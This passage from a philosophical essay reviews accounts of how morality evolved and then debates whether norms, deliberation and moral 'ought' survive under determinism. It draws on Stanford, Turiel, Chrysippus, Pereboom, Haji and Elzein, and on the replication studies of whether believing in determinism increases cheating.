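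Bloom also asked of Curry's theory why we regard cooperation, but not eating ice cream, as a duty when most people like both. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford (2018) tries to answer this in *The Difference Between Ice Cream and Nazis*. If Lena likes strawberry ice cream, she doesn't mind that Piet prefers chocolate. But if she thinks it wrong to desert a partner, she thinks it wrong for Piet too, and would think it wrong for herself even if she stopped caring. We experience moral demands as imposed on us and everyone else by something other than our own wishes, which Stanford calls externalisation.

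He thinks this should puzzle anyone who explains morality by evolution. Natural selection makes animals feed and mate by giving them strong desires, and it could have made us cooperate in the same way, without any sense of obligation. He answers that people who simply enjoyed helping would have been easy to exploit. Someone who feels a norm as an external demand expects others to meet it too, and prefers to deal with those who do. The more strongly Lena feels bound to keep her post, the more she will insist on partners who feel the same, which makes it less likely that others will exploit her good conduct.

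An objector could say that a strong wish for partners who keep their posts would protect Lena just as well. With externalisation, people who adopt a new norm automatically start to demand it of others. The advantage may be that they don't have to acquire the two attitudes separately. This is plausible but difficult to test, because we cannot compare our ancestors with a population that cooperated from preference alone.

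The feeling also has limits. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies to judge various kinds of wrongdoing. In general, people judged an act less harshly if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. If everyone regarded moral demands as binding at all times and places, these details should have made no difference. The pattern fits Stanford's account of what the feeling is for, since people who lived long ago are not potential partners Lena needs to avoid.

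### Is morality a separate category?

Tomasello, Curry and Stanford all assume that moral norms differ from other norms. The philosophers Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich doubt that this distinction is part of human nature. They accept that every known society has norms and that people evolved a capacity to learn and enforce them. But they suspect that the distinction arose in particular cultures and that Western researchers have taken it to be universal.

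The main evidence against them comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues. From the 1970s onwards they asked children about rule-breaking and found that even three- and four-year-olds distinguish two kinds. Children generally say that hitting someone would be wrong everywhere, even if a teacher allowed it, whereas wearing the wrong clothes to school is wrong only if a rule forbids it. The three-year-olds who objected when outsiders caused harm, but not when outsiders made mistakes in a game, made a similar distinction.

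In *Questioning origins*, Rebekka Hufendiek reviews replies to Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objected that the distinction does not hold across cultures. In many cultures people regard rules about loyalty, authority and chastity as binding on everyone whatever the authorities say, though Turiel would have called them conventions. The signs that are supposed to identify moral norms also do not always occur together. Someone may think a white lie morally wrong but trivial, and a colonial official may look down on anyone in the world who breaks the convention of dressing for dinner. Machery and Stich concluded in a recent review that researchers still do not know whether moral norms form a natural category.

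If they are right, the psychology that led the children to correct the puppet, and that would lead them to enforce the hat rule, may be all that evolution supplied. Lena's neighbours could still distinguish, with good reason, between keeping a promise and wearing a hat, but they could not attribute the distinction to an inborn moral sense. Haidt's evidence fits this view, but it also fits the view that all humans distinguish moral norms from other norms and differ in which ones they count as moral.

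### Judgements of value in accounts of the origin

Hufendiek uses the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's idea of a "mixed claim" to explain how a moral view gets into stories about the origin of morality. A mixed claim is about causes or statistics but relies on a value judgement to define at least one of its terms. For example, to test the claim that commuting harms wellbeing, we have to decide whether wellbeing means feeling happy, being satisfied with one's life or flourishing, and this is partly a decision about what makes a life good.

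Tomasello's claim that morality began when early humans came to see each other as equally deserving is partly historical, and evidence could count for or against that part. It also rests on a judgement that equal respect, rather than kindness or loyalty, makes a creature moral. The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces the root of morality much further back, to mammals' attachments to their young and companions. Tomasello could accept everything she says about mammals and still consider these attachments only a precursor to morality. They agree on much of the history, and their remaining disagreement is about which part of it counts as morality.

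Hufendiek wants researchers to state these judgements rather than remove them from the science. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm did this when he opened a book on the egalitarian politics of early hunter-gatherers by saying that, as a democrat, he had his heart in the subject. Readers then know to ask whether equality is really that old, or whether dominance is older. Hidden judgements can make an argument circular. If someone picks out equality as the first function of ethics because he values it, he cannot then argue that it is valuable because it came first. Hufendiek finds something close to this in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's theory of moral progress.

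She also holds that researchers make a mixed claim even when they choose a definition of morality only because it is easy to study. This seems too strong. A historian can define duelling codes and trace their origins without thinking that gentlemen ought to fight. Curry could likewise use "moral" to mean whatever a community calls good or bad conduct, and leave open whether the community is right. Hufendiek replies that communities do not separate their moral norms from their other norms in any agreed way, so the researcher must either draw the line or end up studying norms in general.

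## How norms guide people whose actions are determined

People learn norms and mostly keep them, whether or not moral norms differ in kind from other norms. Determinism can make this seem pointless. If the past and the laws of nature settled long ago whether Piet would keep his post, it is hard to see how teaching him to keep it, or his resolving to keep it, could make a difference.

### The lazy argument

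The Stoics, an ancient school of philosophers, believed that everything is determined by fate, meaning an unbroken chain of causes. Cicero's *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, preserves an argument their critics made against this view. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The Greeks called this the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

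The Stoic Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together. Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to get better. The first two examples don't quite match the case of illness, since people sometimes recover without a doctor, while nobody wrestles without an opponent. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, therefore takes Chrysippus to mean that whatever helps to cause an event is fated along with it.

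The lazy argument goes wrong when it moves from "you will recover" to "you would recover even if you did nothing". Suppose Lena has an infected wound, and the past and the laws of nature determine that she calls a doctor on Monday, the doctor drains the wound, and she is well by Friday. Her recovery is then settled, but it is still true that she would have died without the doctor.

Determinism is the claim that earlier events fix later ones. Fatalism, as philosophers now usually use the word, is the claim that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. D'Holbach called his own view fatalism, but he was not a fatalist in this sense. Fatalism is true of some outcomes, since Lena will die one day whatever she does. It is not true of every outcome, because some actions, such as draining infected wounds, make a difference.

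### A norm as one of the causes

Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder on a slope. Someone has to push it, but it keeps rolling because of its shape, and a square block might have stayed where it was. In Hildebrandt's example, the push is the sight of a chocolate cake on a buffet, and whether a person eats the cake depends on what she likes, what she believes about her health and how disciplined she is. The comparison leaves out the fact that people can change one another's character by talking, which matters for norms.

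Suppose Piet hunts with Lena again the following autumn, and another hare runs past. As a boy he learned that hunters keep their posts, and like the three-year-olds who corrected the puppet, he took this to be the right way to hunt. That didn't keep him at his post last year. But afterwards Lena refused to hunt with him for a month, and the neighbours talked about him. The prospect of another month like that deters him, as the fine did in the public goods game, because he would lose more by chasing the hare than he would gain.

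He also remembers how he felt that evening, when he had eaten and Lena's children had not. This memory can hold him back even when nobody would find out. Because he knows by now that hares tempt him, he has eaten a good breakfast and chosen a spot where he can see little of the meadow. When the hare appears, he still feels tempted, but he stays where he is.

None of this requires libertarian free will. If determinism is true, the past determined that Piet would stay, through the teaching, Lena's anger, his guilt and his breakfast. If any one of these had been missing, he might have gone.

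A fence across the valley could also have kept him there, whether or not he understood what it was for. The norm works through his understanding, so he can apply it to cases that nobody mentioned when he learned it. This also explains why people rebuke some failures and not others, as d'Holbach argued about the law. *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?* (Trakakis, 2007) describes an example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in which it makes sense for a teacher to blame a pupil who was too lazy to do his homework, because this may change what he does next time, but not one who was too ill. Pereboom thinks that a wrongdoer can often change by coming to see the reasons for himself. On his account, Lena could ask Piet why he left and whether he thinks it was right, hoping that he will recognise a tendency in himself that he would be better off without.

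The rule about ceremonial hats could guide Piet in the same way. Whether it can be true that people whose actions are determined ought to follow a norm is a separate question.

### Deliberating as a determinist

A norm guides Piet partly because he considers it when deciding what to do, but some philosophers believe that a determinist cannot consistently deliberate. Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen argued that anyone deciding between two actions must believe she can do either. If determinism leaves only one of them open, a determinist who deliberates seems to contradict herself.

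Pereboom replies that the openness we need is a matter of what we know. According to Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom sets two conditions for deliberating rationally. The first is that the person must not be certain that she will, or that she won't, do any of the things she is considering, and must not believe that doing any of them conflicts with something she treats as settled. Piet meets this condition at noon. He may be sure that the past has fixed what he will do, but he would need to know an enormous amount about the past and the laws of nature to work out what it is.

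An example from van Inwagen shows that this is not enough. You are in a room with two doors and know that one is locked, but not which. For each door, you are uncertain whether you will leave by it. You can decide which handle to try first, but it seems you cannot decide which door to leave by. A determinist seems to be in a similar position, since she believes that only one of her options is open and does not know which.

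Pereboom's second condition deals with this case. For each action, the person must believe that if she deliberated and judged it best, she would normally do it because of that judgement. In the room you don't believe this, because judging the left door best will not unlock it. Piet can believe it. Had he judged it best to stay, he would normally have stayed, and this is true even if the past fixed what he would judge.

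The hardest case for this account comes from Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*. Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to send the $1,000 to Oxfam. She believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to settle which she will press. While she is thinking, they will briefly make her more or less selfish, depending on the result, and this will fix her decision. She does not know how the coin landed, so she meets the first condition. Cohen argues that she also meets the second, because it concerns only what she would do under normal conditions, and she knows that these are not normal. Yet it seems absurd for her to deliberate about which button to press when the neuroscientists have already settled it.

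Cohen then changes the story step by step. The neuroscientists might have programmed Betty at birth, or her community's training might have fixed how she reasons, or she might simply believe in determinism. He finds no relevant difference between these cases, and concludes that a determinist cannot deliberate rationally either. David Widerker's *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) makes the related complaint that Pereboom cannot explain why deliberation would be irrational in one such scenario but acceptable for the determinist.

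Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, accepts that the cases are alike but draws the opposite conclusion. He is a determinist who deliberated one morning about what to wear, and he thinks Betty can deliberate too. Cohen had compared her to Alex, who is watching billiards on television and cannot deliberate about which ball should go into the pocket. Caruso points out that nothing Alex does affects the ball, whereas Betty's own decision is among the causes of her pressing a button. Cohen had anticipated this reply and thought it ad hoc, but he admitted that the two sides had reached a stalemate.

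There may be a simpler solution. In Cohen's first case, Betty will press the left button if the neuroscientists make her more selfish, *whatever she judges best*. Her judgement therefore makes no difference to what she does, just as yours makes no difference to the locked door. In an ordinary deterministic world, people's judgements do make a difference, since someone who had judged differently would usually have acted differently. Cohen could change the story so that the neuroscientists work by changing what Betty judges best. But then they would be doing roughly what an eloquent friend does, and it would be much less obvious that she has no reason to deliberate.

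### Whether determinism refutes itself

A more ambitious argument is that nobody could be justified in believing determinism if it were true. Epicurus thought that someone who says everything happens by necessity cannot find fault with someone who denies it, since by his own theory the denial happens by necessity too. Robert Lockie developed the idea in his 2018 book *Free Will and Epistemology*. In his view, a justified belief is one held while meeting one's duties as a thinker, such as following the evidence. If "ought" implies "can", people have such duties only if they are able to meet them. Determinism takes away the ability to believe otherwise, and Lockie concludes that it takes away justification as well.

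Elzein and Pernu (2019), in *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?*, grant Lockie, for the sake of argument, that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise and that "ought" implies "can" in that strict sense. Suppose Lena is a determinist and the past fixed this belief. She was then unable to conclude that determinism is false, so it is not the case that she ought to have concluded it, and she has no justification for that conclusion. This is no problem for her, since she thinks the evidence supports determinism anyway. Lockie needs to show that she has no justification for concluding that determinism is true.

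To get that result, he needs the further principle that a person ought to do something only if she is able *not* to do it. (He could also get it by claiming that people have a duty only where they would be responsible for fulfilling it, and that responsibility requires alternatives.) Elzein and Pernu think this principle is false. You probably could not hold your hand in a flame for five minutes, but you still ought not to. You cannot help believing that 1 + 1 = 2, but this does not weaken your reasons for believing it. They say that "ought" implies "can" is plausible because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, whereas it is not unreasonable to demand what a person will do anyway.

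Lockie also argues that if determinism left no beliefs unjustified, we could not understand what it means to call a belief justified, just as someone who could not make sense of a thing not being red could not use the word "red". Elzein and Pernu answer that we can understand a word by imagining cases it would fit, even if there are none. They add that a thinker needs the ability to tell strong evidence from weak, which she can have even if she never believes anything on weak evidence.

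This seems to be a good answer to Lockie, but Epicurus was partly right if we accept the premises that Elzein and Pernu grant Lockie. Lena can say that her opponent's evidence is poor, but not that he ought to have reached a different conclusion, because he was unable to. Whether this is a reason to reject one of the premises depends on what "can" means in the principle that "ought" implies "can".

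### Whether doubting free will makes people behave worse

Even if determinists can consistently deliberate, people who come to believe in determinism might stop bothering to. Alexander of Aphrodisias, writing around AD 200, made this into a kind of wager. He argues that if determinism is true and we wrongly deny it, our mistake is only verbal, because we will do what we were always going to do. If it is false and we wrongly believe it, we will become lazy and leave undone much that we ought to have done. So it is safer not to believe in determinism. Hildebrandt thinks this is the best of Alexander's arguments against the Stoics, because it requires only that ordinary people might become lazy, not that they would be right to. Some could doubt that they control their actions in a way that makes effort worthwhile, since they did not choose the character they act from.

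The half of the wager that assumes determinism is true repeats the mistake in the lazy argument. In that case, a false belief in free will is a cause like any other, and it may lead people to do things they otherwise would not have done, such as harming others they think deserve it. So we have to ask how each belief affects people.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky does not believe in libertarian free will, but he thinks that if most people stopped believing in it they would lose much that matters to them, including the sense that they can deserve blame for their actions, respect for achievement and some of the meaning of their lives. "We cannot live well with the full truth", he writes. He proposes that we leave the illusion of libertarian free will alone and even encourage it. This would not mean tricking anybody, because most people already have the illusion and do not know that it is one.

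Trakakis gives three replies. First, some people will discover the truth, as Smilansky has, and it is unclear how they could keep thinking of themselves and others as free. Second, the proposal assumes that morality and personal relationships would suffer without the belief, which sceptics such as Pereboom deny. Third, the illusion harms people. If nobody is truly blameworthy, the people we despise and imprison for their actions suffer for a false reason, often without any benefit to themselves. This third reply has force even if Smilansky is right about everything else, because the people who would gain from the illusion are not always the ones it would harm.

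Psychologists can test part of Smilansky's prediction. Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, reported two experiments that seemed to support it. In the first, 30 people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick, either one that denied free will or one about consciousness that did not mention it. They then did 20 sums on a computer for money. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it and work honestly. Those who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear more often, by a large margin of 0.88 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average).

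In the second experiment, 122 people in five groups worked on 15 test questions for a dollar per correct answer. Some groups could overpay themselves without anyone finding out. The group that could do this and had read statements in favour of determinism took more money than any other group. A group that read the same statements but could not cheat earned less, which suggests that the statements had not simply made people better at the questions.

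The result became famous, but other researchers then had trouble repeating it. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues report five studies with 162, 283, 268, 804 and 982 participants. Two tested only whether the statements changed people's belief in free will, and the other three also gave people a chance to cheat. The researchers describe their efforts as "largely unsuccessful".

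An earlier attempt at replication had also failed, perhaps because Crick's passage was hard to understand or because the questionnaire about free will was unreliable. *Many Labs 5* tested these explanations by giving some of its 621 participants the earlier materials and the rest an easier text and a better questionnaire. With either set of materials, reading against free will did not change people's belief in it, and the effect on cheating was 0.076 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.082 to 0.22. The top of that range is a quarter of the effect in the first experiment of 2008. Because the texts did not change belief, this part of the study could not show what such a change would do. But participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat.

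By 2022 psychologists had pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They found that texts and statements denying free will do lower belief in it, by about 0.29 standard deviations, and raise belief in determinism. The drop in belief in free will would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. They found no good evidence that these changes in belief affect how people behave.

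A shift this small makes effects on conduct hard to detect. Suppose that lowering belief in free will by one standard deviation increased cheating by 0.3 standard deviations. A text that lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then increase cheating by only about 0.09, and a single experiment would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the large effects reported in 2008, but not against small ones.

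It is even weaker evidence about what would happen if a whole society stopped believing in free will. Participants, many of them students, read something for a few minutes and then return to a world where everyone else still believes in it. Their parents taught them to be honest long before, and their friends will be just as angry if they cheat. If the people around them also became sceptics, they might raise their children differently and react differently to people like Piet. Since norms work largely through teaching and reactions, these changes could affect conduct far more than anyone's private opinion about free will. They could make it worse, as Smilansky expects, or better, as Pereboom hopes. Comparing people who already doubt free will with people who don't would not settle this either, because the belief may partly result from other attitudes, such as a wish to punish.

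The experiments also do not separate determinism from fatalism. Someone who spends a few minutes reading that free will is an illusion may well conclude that effort is useless, which is the lazy argument again. To find out which of the two ideas affects readers, researchers could also give half of them Chrysippus's answer to that argument.

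## Whether "ought" survives if no one could have done otherwise

Lena says that Piet ought to have stayed at his post. This seems to imply that he could have stayed, but if the past fixed everything he does, it seems that he could not. A norm can still influence Piet in that case, but this does not make Lena's complaint true, since people also influence one another with falsehoods.

### Kant on freedom and the moral law

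Immanuel Kant thought that the moral law binds only a free will. He accepted that every event in nature, including every human action, has earlier causes that make it inevitable. He also held that duty commands only what we can do. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he wrote that if we look only at the course of nature, "ought" has "no significance whatever", because nothing in nature can be other than it is. Yet we judge that people ought not to have done things that, as natural events, were bound to happen.

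Kant dismissed compatibilism. He thought that a person whose own desires determine what he does has only the freedom of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once someone winds it. For Kant, morality requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin an action without any earlier cause determining it.

To fit this power into a determined world, Kant distinguished things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. Piet's leaving, as an event in nature, follows from earlier events, but Piet as he is in himself may freely originate it. Kant claimed that this idea contains no contradiction and that morality gives us a practical reason to believe it, but he did not claim to know that anyone has this power.

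Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, agrees that Kant's view is consistent but finds it hard to believe. If people make free choices that no natural cause determines, we would expect some of those choices, in the long run, to depart from what the laws of nature predict, but on Kant's view they never do. God might have created only free beings whose choices would match the laws he intended, but this explanation helps only people who accept the theology.

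Pereboom also questions the practical reason for believing that we are free. If "Piet ought to have stayed" is true only if Piet is free, believing that he is free does not make the judgement true. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) Kant added that we encounter the moral law as a fact, and that when I recognise that I acted wrongly, I already presuppose that I could have acted otherwise. Pereboom thinks this allows us to presuppose freedom while we make moral judgements, but gives us no theoretical knowledge that we have it. A determinist can therefore agree with Kant about the presupposition and still conclude that the judgements are false.

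### Haji's argument

Haji has developed an argument of this kind since the 1990s. The version in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (Haji 2021) does not depend on a theory of the self behind appearances. It runs as follows, with "wrong" in place of his "impermissible".

1. A person has an obligation to do something only if he can do it.
2. An act is wrong for a person if and only if he has an obligation not to do it.
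3. So an act is wrong for a person only if he can avoid it.
4. If determinism is true, nobody can ever do anything other than what he does.
5. So if determinism is true, nothing is ever wrong for anyone.
6. If an act is obligatory, failing to do it is wrong. So if determinism is true, nothing is obligatory either.

If it was wrong for Piet to leave, then he had an obligation not to leave (second step), so he was able not to leave (first step). This gives the third step. The fourth step rests on the consequence argument. Nobody can change the past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail that Piet leaves at noon, so Piet cannot change that either.

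Haji thinks that permission disappears along with obligation. An optional act is one a person may do or not do, and he needs to be able to do either. If Piet had no alternative, his leaving was neither wrong nor morally all right.

Some philosophers deny that "ought" implies "can" because of an example by Harry Frankfurt. In Haji's version, Jones decides on his own to steal some pears. Unknown to him, a man called Black is watching and would have forced him to steal if he had shown any sign of holding back. Jones shows none, so Black does nothing. Jones seems blameworthy even though he could not have avoided stealing. John Martin Fischer concludes that Jones also ought not to have stolen, and so rejects the principle. Haji replies that the example shows at most that blame does not require alternatives. In his view, Jones had no obligation to refrain because he could not refrain, so the theft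 was "amoral". Pereboom agrees with Haji on this point. He argues that "You ought not to steal" directs a person to refrain, which makes no sense if he cannot, whereas blaming him does not direct him to do anything.

### Whether ordinary people accept the principle

Haji treats the principle that "ought" implies "can" as highly plausible, but several teams, whose dispute Morris describes, have tested whether people who are not philosophers accept it. Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri ran one study, and Vladimir Chituc, Paul Henne, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Felipe De Brigard ran another. In both, participants read about people who were unable to do something, made moral judgements about them, and seemed to say that they had obligations they could not meet. The second study, *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral 'Ought' Judgments for Impossible Actions*, attributes these judgements to blame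 rather than ability. Caruso took the findings to support the claim that the principle is "a philosopher's invention".

Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa objected that the wording in both studies was too ambiguous to show whether participants accepted the principle. When they repeated Buckwalter and Turri's experiments with clearer wording, the results reversed, and participants mostly made judgements that fit the principle, "at least in cases in which the inability is not self-imposed". Morris finds this study more accurate and uses it against sceptics. He thinks that because sceptics appeal to ordinary usage when they define free will, they have to respect it here as well.

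The exception for self-imposed inability fits the explanation in terms of blame. If Piet had drunk himself unconscious before the hunt, people might still say that he ought to have been at his post, though they would not say it if he had broken his leg. They may mean only that he ought to have stayed sober, which he was able to do that morning.

Even if people accept the principle, they may not accept it in the sense Haji's argument requires. Someone can excuse a man with a broken leg without agreeing to excuse a man with healthy legs whenever the past and the laws of nature determined what he would do.

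### Whether only unfulfilled duties disappear

Elzein grants, for the sake of argument, that "ought" implies "can" and that determinism removes every alternative, but she argues that Haji's conclusion still does not follow. Suppose Piet had stayed. Under determinism he could not have left, but he could stay, because he did. The principle therefore allows that he had a duty to stay, and that leaving would have been wrong, since he was able to avoid leaving. The mistake in the list above is in the fifth step, because the earlier steps show only that nothing anybody *does* is wrong, which leaves room for wrong acts that nobody commits.

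To remove the duties that people fulfil, Haji needs the further principle that "ought" implies "able not to", which he defended explicitly in a 2002 book. Lockie needs the same principle for his claim that determinism refutes itself.

Elzein's main objection to the principle that "ought" implies "able not to" rests on an example. She could not cut off a healthy child's arms with a chainsaw, whatever anyone paid her, so the principle implies that she has no duty to refrain. Yet the horror of the act seems to explain both why she cannot do it and why she must not. She thinks she deserves no praise for refraining, but that is a separate question from whether she has a duty to refrain.

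She gives another example in which she does not know what she is able to do. It would be wrong for her to take a knife from her kitchen, go outside and kill a stranger with it, but she has no idea whether she physically could. If the principle were true, she would have to find out before she could know whether the killing would be wrong. If she could not do it, trying to kill the stranger would be wrong but killing him would not.

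Haji supports the principle partly by symmetry with "ought" implies "can". Elzein replies, as she and Pernu did to Lockie, that only a demand for the impossible is unreasonable. Haji also argues from the theory that we ought to bring about the best future open to us. The sun rises tomorrow in all the futures open to us, so the theory seems to give us a duty to make it rise. Requiring that we be able to do otherwise removes this absurd duty. Elzein removes it by requiring instead that the outcome depend on our intentions, as whether she harms a child does and the sunrise does not.

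Pereboom agrees with Elzein that a parent who cannot help feeding her child still ought to feed the child, but when he asked a class of 70 undergraduates, a majority sided with Haji, who denies this. The chainsaw case is stronger evidence than either judgment about the parent, because Haji's principle would excuse people from the duties they are most certain of.

If Elzein is right, then under determinism people have all the duties they fulfil and no others. Nobody ever fails in a duty, because anyone who does not do something had no duty to do it. She tests how much this matters with the case of Ada, who is alone with her rich uncle when he collapses with a heart attack. His wife has just died, and he was about to change his will, which leaves everything to Ada and nothing to his two small children. Nobody knows she is there. On this view, if determinism is true and Ada walks away, she never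 had a duty to call an ambulance.

Elzein argues that this should make no difference to Ada's decision. Her duty would come from what is at stake, her uncle's life and his children's future, and these matter just as much whether or not she has a duty. Until she decides, she has no reason to think that calling is the option she cannot take. Doubt about whether she can call would not excuse her from trying, just as someone unsure whether a hospital's generator button works should still press it during a power cut.

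Aisha's case is a reply to the suspicion that people would try to escape their duties. She plans to give blood, and realises that a holiday in sub-Saharan Africa would make her ineligible for at least a year, which would free her from the duty. If she cares about the patients, she will not see this as a reason to go, and may see it as a reason to stay home.

This reassures someone deciding what to do, but is much less reassuring to anyone looking back. Suppose that Ada walks away and her uncle dies. His children can say that she was greedy and that what she did was terrible for them. They cannot truly say that she ought to have called an ambulance, and Lena cannot truly say that Piet ought to have stayed. Elzein compares duties that we can escape with those of promising and parenthood, which we also choose to take on. But breaking a promise does not cancel it, whereas Ada cancels her duty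 by neglecting it. Elzein admits that the result seems paradoxical, and suggests that anyone who cannot accept it should ask whether the "can" that "ought" implies is the same "can" that determinism removes.

### What "can" means

Compatibilists say that "ought" requires "can" only in a weak sense. In the strong sense, the one in libertarian free will, a person can do otherwise only if he could do so with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they are. The weak sense allows small differences in them. In its simplest version, a person could have done otherwise if he would have done so had he wanted to. The fourth step of Haji's argument is true in the strong sense but false in the weak one, and he regards this as the most promising reply.

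Pereboom supports the weak sense with an example he has used with Michael McKenna. Mario, a native Italian speaker who is also fluent in English, orders in English at an Italian restaurant in New York, though the menu is in both languages and the waiter is Italian. A friend says, "You could have ordered in Italian!" This seems true, but under determinism it would be false if we had to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed. The table compares Mario's case with two others, assuming determinism.

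| Could the person have done otherwise? | With the same past and laws | If the person had wanted to | As a general skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario orders in English | No | Yes | Yes |
| Piet goes after the hare | No | Yes | Yes |
| A driver's car breaks down on the way to the airport | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters for Haji's answer in his 2023 book. A cyclist keeps the general ability to ride while she is asleep or has no bicycle. Her ability becomes more specific as she gets a bicycle, time to ride it and a clear head. Haji argues that once we may vary the past, there is no principled limit on how far we vary it, and a person could count as able to do something just because he has the general skill. That kind of ability would be too weak for obligation, since the stranded driver still knows how to drive. Haji adds that compatibilists can't simply stipulate that obligation requires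 a specific ability, because their reasons for saying so would already assume the weak sense of ability.

Pereboom finds this last claim doubtful. People with no view about determinism can see that the stranded driver has no duty to reach the airport. Compatibilists can use such cases to settle how specific the ability must be before arguing about whether it is weak or strong. This seems right, and Mario's ability is as specific as anyone could require.

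The simple test needs repair. If it asks what a person would do if she *chose* to, the woman with a phobia of water counts as able to save the drowning child, which seems wrong. It may help to ask whether stronger reasons would have changed what the person did. Nothing anyone offered would get her into the water, but Piet stayed at his post the following autumn, when he had more to lose by leaving.

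Mario's case shows that "could have" often has the weak sense, but an incompatibilist can reply that nobody demanded Italian of him. A moral demand may require more. Whether it does depends partly on why we accept the principle. If we accept it because we should not demand the impossible, the weak sense seems to be enough, because Piet would have met the demand if he had given it more weight, and Lena's demand could have helped cause him to do that. The incompatibilist will answer that, given the past, Piet could not have given it more weight. The two sides disagree about whether that makes the demand unfair, and Mario's case cannot settle the question.

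### "Ought" for those who reject the weak sense

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) argues that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were able, on some occasion, to act otherwise. He starts from a seemingly trivial premise: if someone is deciding between two acts and ought to do one of them, then that act is the right answer to "Which ought I to do?" Suppose Piet asks a neighbour whether he ought to stay or go after the hare. If Piet ought to stay, the right answer is "You ought to stay". But this seems a bad answer if Piet is unable to stay, just as it would be bad advice to tell a man with a broken leg to run for help.

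Ma, in *Culpability Without Ability*, defends hard determinism against this moral advice argument. Ma holds that advice is mainly an attempt to influence what someone does, not a report of a fact that presupposes an ability in the strong sense. Advice can be correct as long as the person would do the act if he received the advice and accepted it. The neighbour's answer passes this test, but telling the injured man to run does not. Ma treats complaints about the past similarly. "Piet ought to have stayed" means roughly that staying would have been the correct advice beforehand, so Lena's complaint can be true even though Piet left.

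This is very close to the weak sense of "can". Ma and the compatibilist agree that Piet would have stayed if he had taken the advice, but disagree about whether that counts as an ability to do otherwise. Passing the test is also not enough to make advice good, since Piet might equally have taken a suggestion to rob Lena, so something else must make staying the better course.

Kuo, in *Hard Determinism and the Moral 'Ought'*, proposes that "ought" expresses moral desirability. A lecturer on television can sensibly tell viewers that they ought to keep some savings for emergencies without knowing which of them can afford to, because she means that it is financially desirable. Similarly, "You ought to keep your promises" means that keeping them is morally desirable, which may be true even of someone who will turn out to be unable to do it. Kuo thinks that this truth does not depend on what anyone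 wants, but that it gives a reason to act only to people who want to do what is morally good. Kant would have objected that duty also binds people who lack that desire.

The most detailed version is in Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, which distinguishes an "ought" that demands a particular act of a particular person from an "ought" that says what would be good. We use the second when we say that Larry, after a run of undeserved misfortune, ought to win the lottery, without implying that he can do anything about it. Pereboom thinks determinism threatens the "ought" of demand. It would be mistaken and unfair to tell a husband who could not control his abusive behaviour that he ought not to have hit his wife on that occasion. But we can still say that it would be better if he stopped, and recommend that he stop, provided that he may become able to and that saying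 so may help. Pereboom calls this the "ought" of axiological recommendation, where "axiological" means concerned with value.

Pereboom also tries to keep the word "wrong" by rejecting Haji's second step. If a psychopath's disorder makes him unable to avoid deceiving someone, he may have no obligation to refrain, but his deceit still seems wrong. Pereboom suggests that an act is wrong when it is so much worse than the alternatives that protesting against it is justified, largely by the good the protest may do. He acknowledges that, on this account, we cannot justify a protest by pointing out that the act was wrong.

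Nelkin, in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, doubts that recommendations alone can preserve so much of morality. She points out that the threat to obligation does not depend on determinism. Pereboom himself argues that chance events in the brain would give a person no more control over his choices than determinism does. If "ought" requires control, and not just the possibility of acting otherwise, then a sceptic cannot protect obligation by staying neutral about determinism.

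She also thinks that an "ought" that only ranks outcomes changes what morality requires of us. In an example she borrows from Philippa Foot, "don't shout" forbids shouting, whereas "see to it that there is no shouting" may require someone to shout for silence. Similarly, if all we can say is that fewer violations of rights would be better, it may be better to violate one person's rights to prevent two other violations. Pereboom answers that respect for rights is itself one of the good outcomes, and that schemes such as framing an innocent man to prevent a riot usually come to light and do great harm. He accepts that his view still requires some revision of ordinary morality.

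Nelkin's other example is friendship. Two people may enjoy each other's company, but if neither has any more obligation to help the other than to help a stranger, we may doubt that they are friends. Pereboom replies that friends can have commitments in place of obligations. He understands a commitment as a recommendation to oneself that one resolves to honour. If one friend seems about to abandon a commitment, the other may protest.

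This describes much of what goes on between friends, but it leaves out part of what Piet's promise gave Lena. Piet can withdraw a recommendation he has made to himself, but he cannot release himself from a promise to her. On Pereboom's account, her protest also has to be justified, mainly by improving Piet, protecting people or repairing the relationship. If Piet were leaving the valley for good and no protest could do any of this, she could still say it would have been better if he had stayed, but she would have little basis for saying he owed it to her.

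## Blame, desert and punishment without libertarian free will

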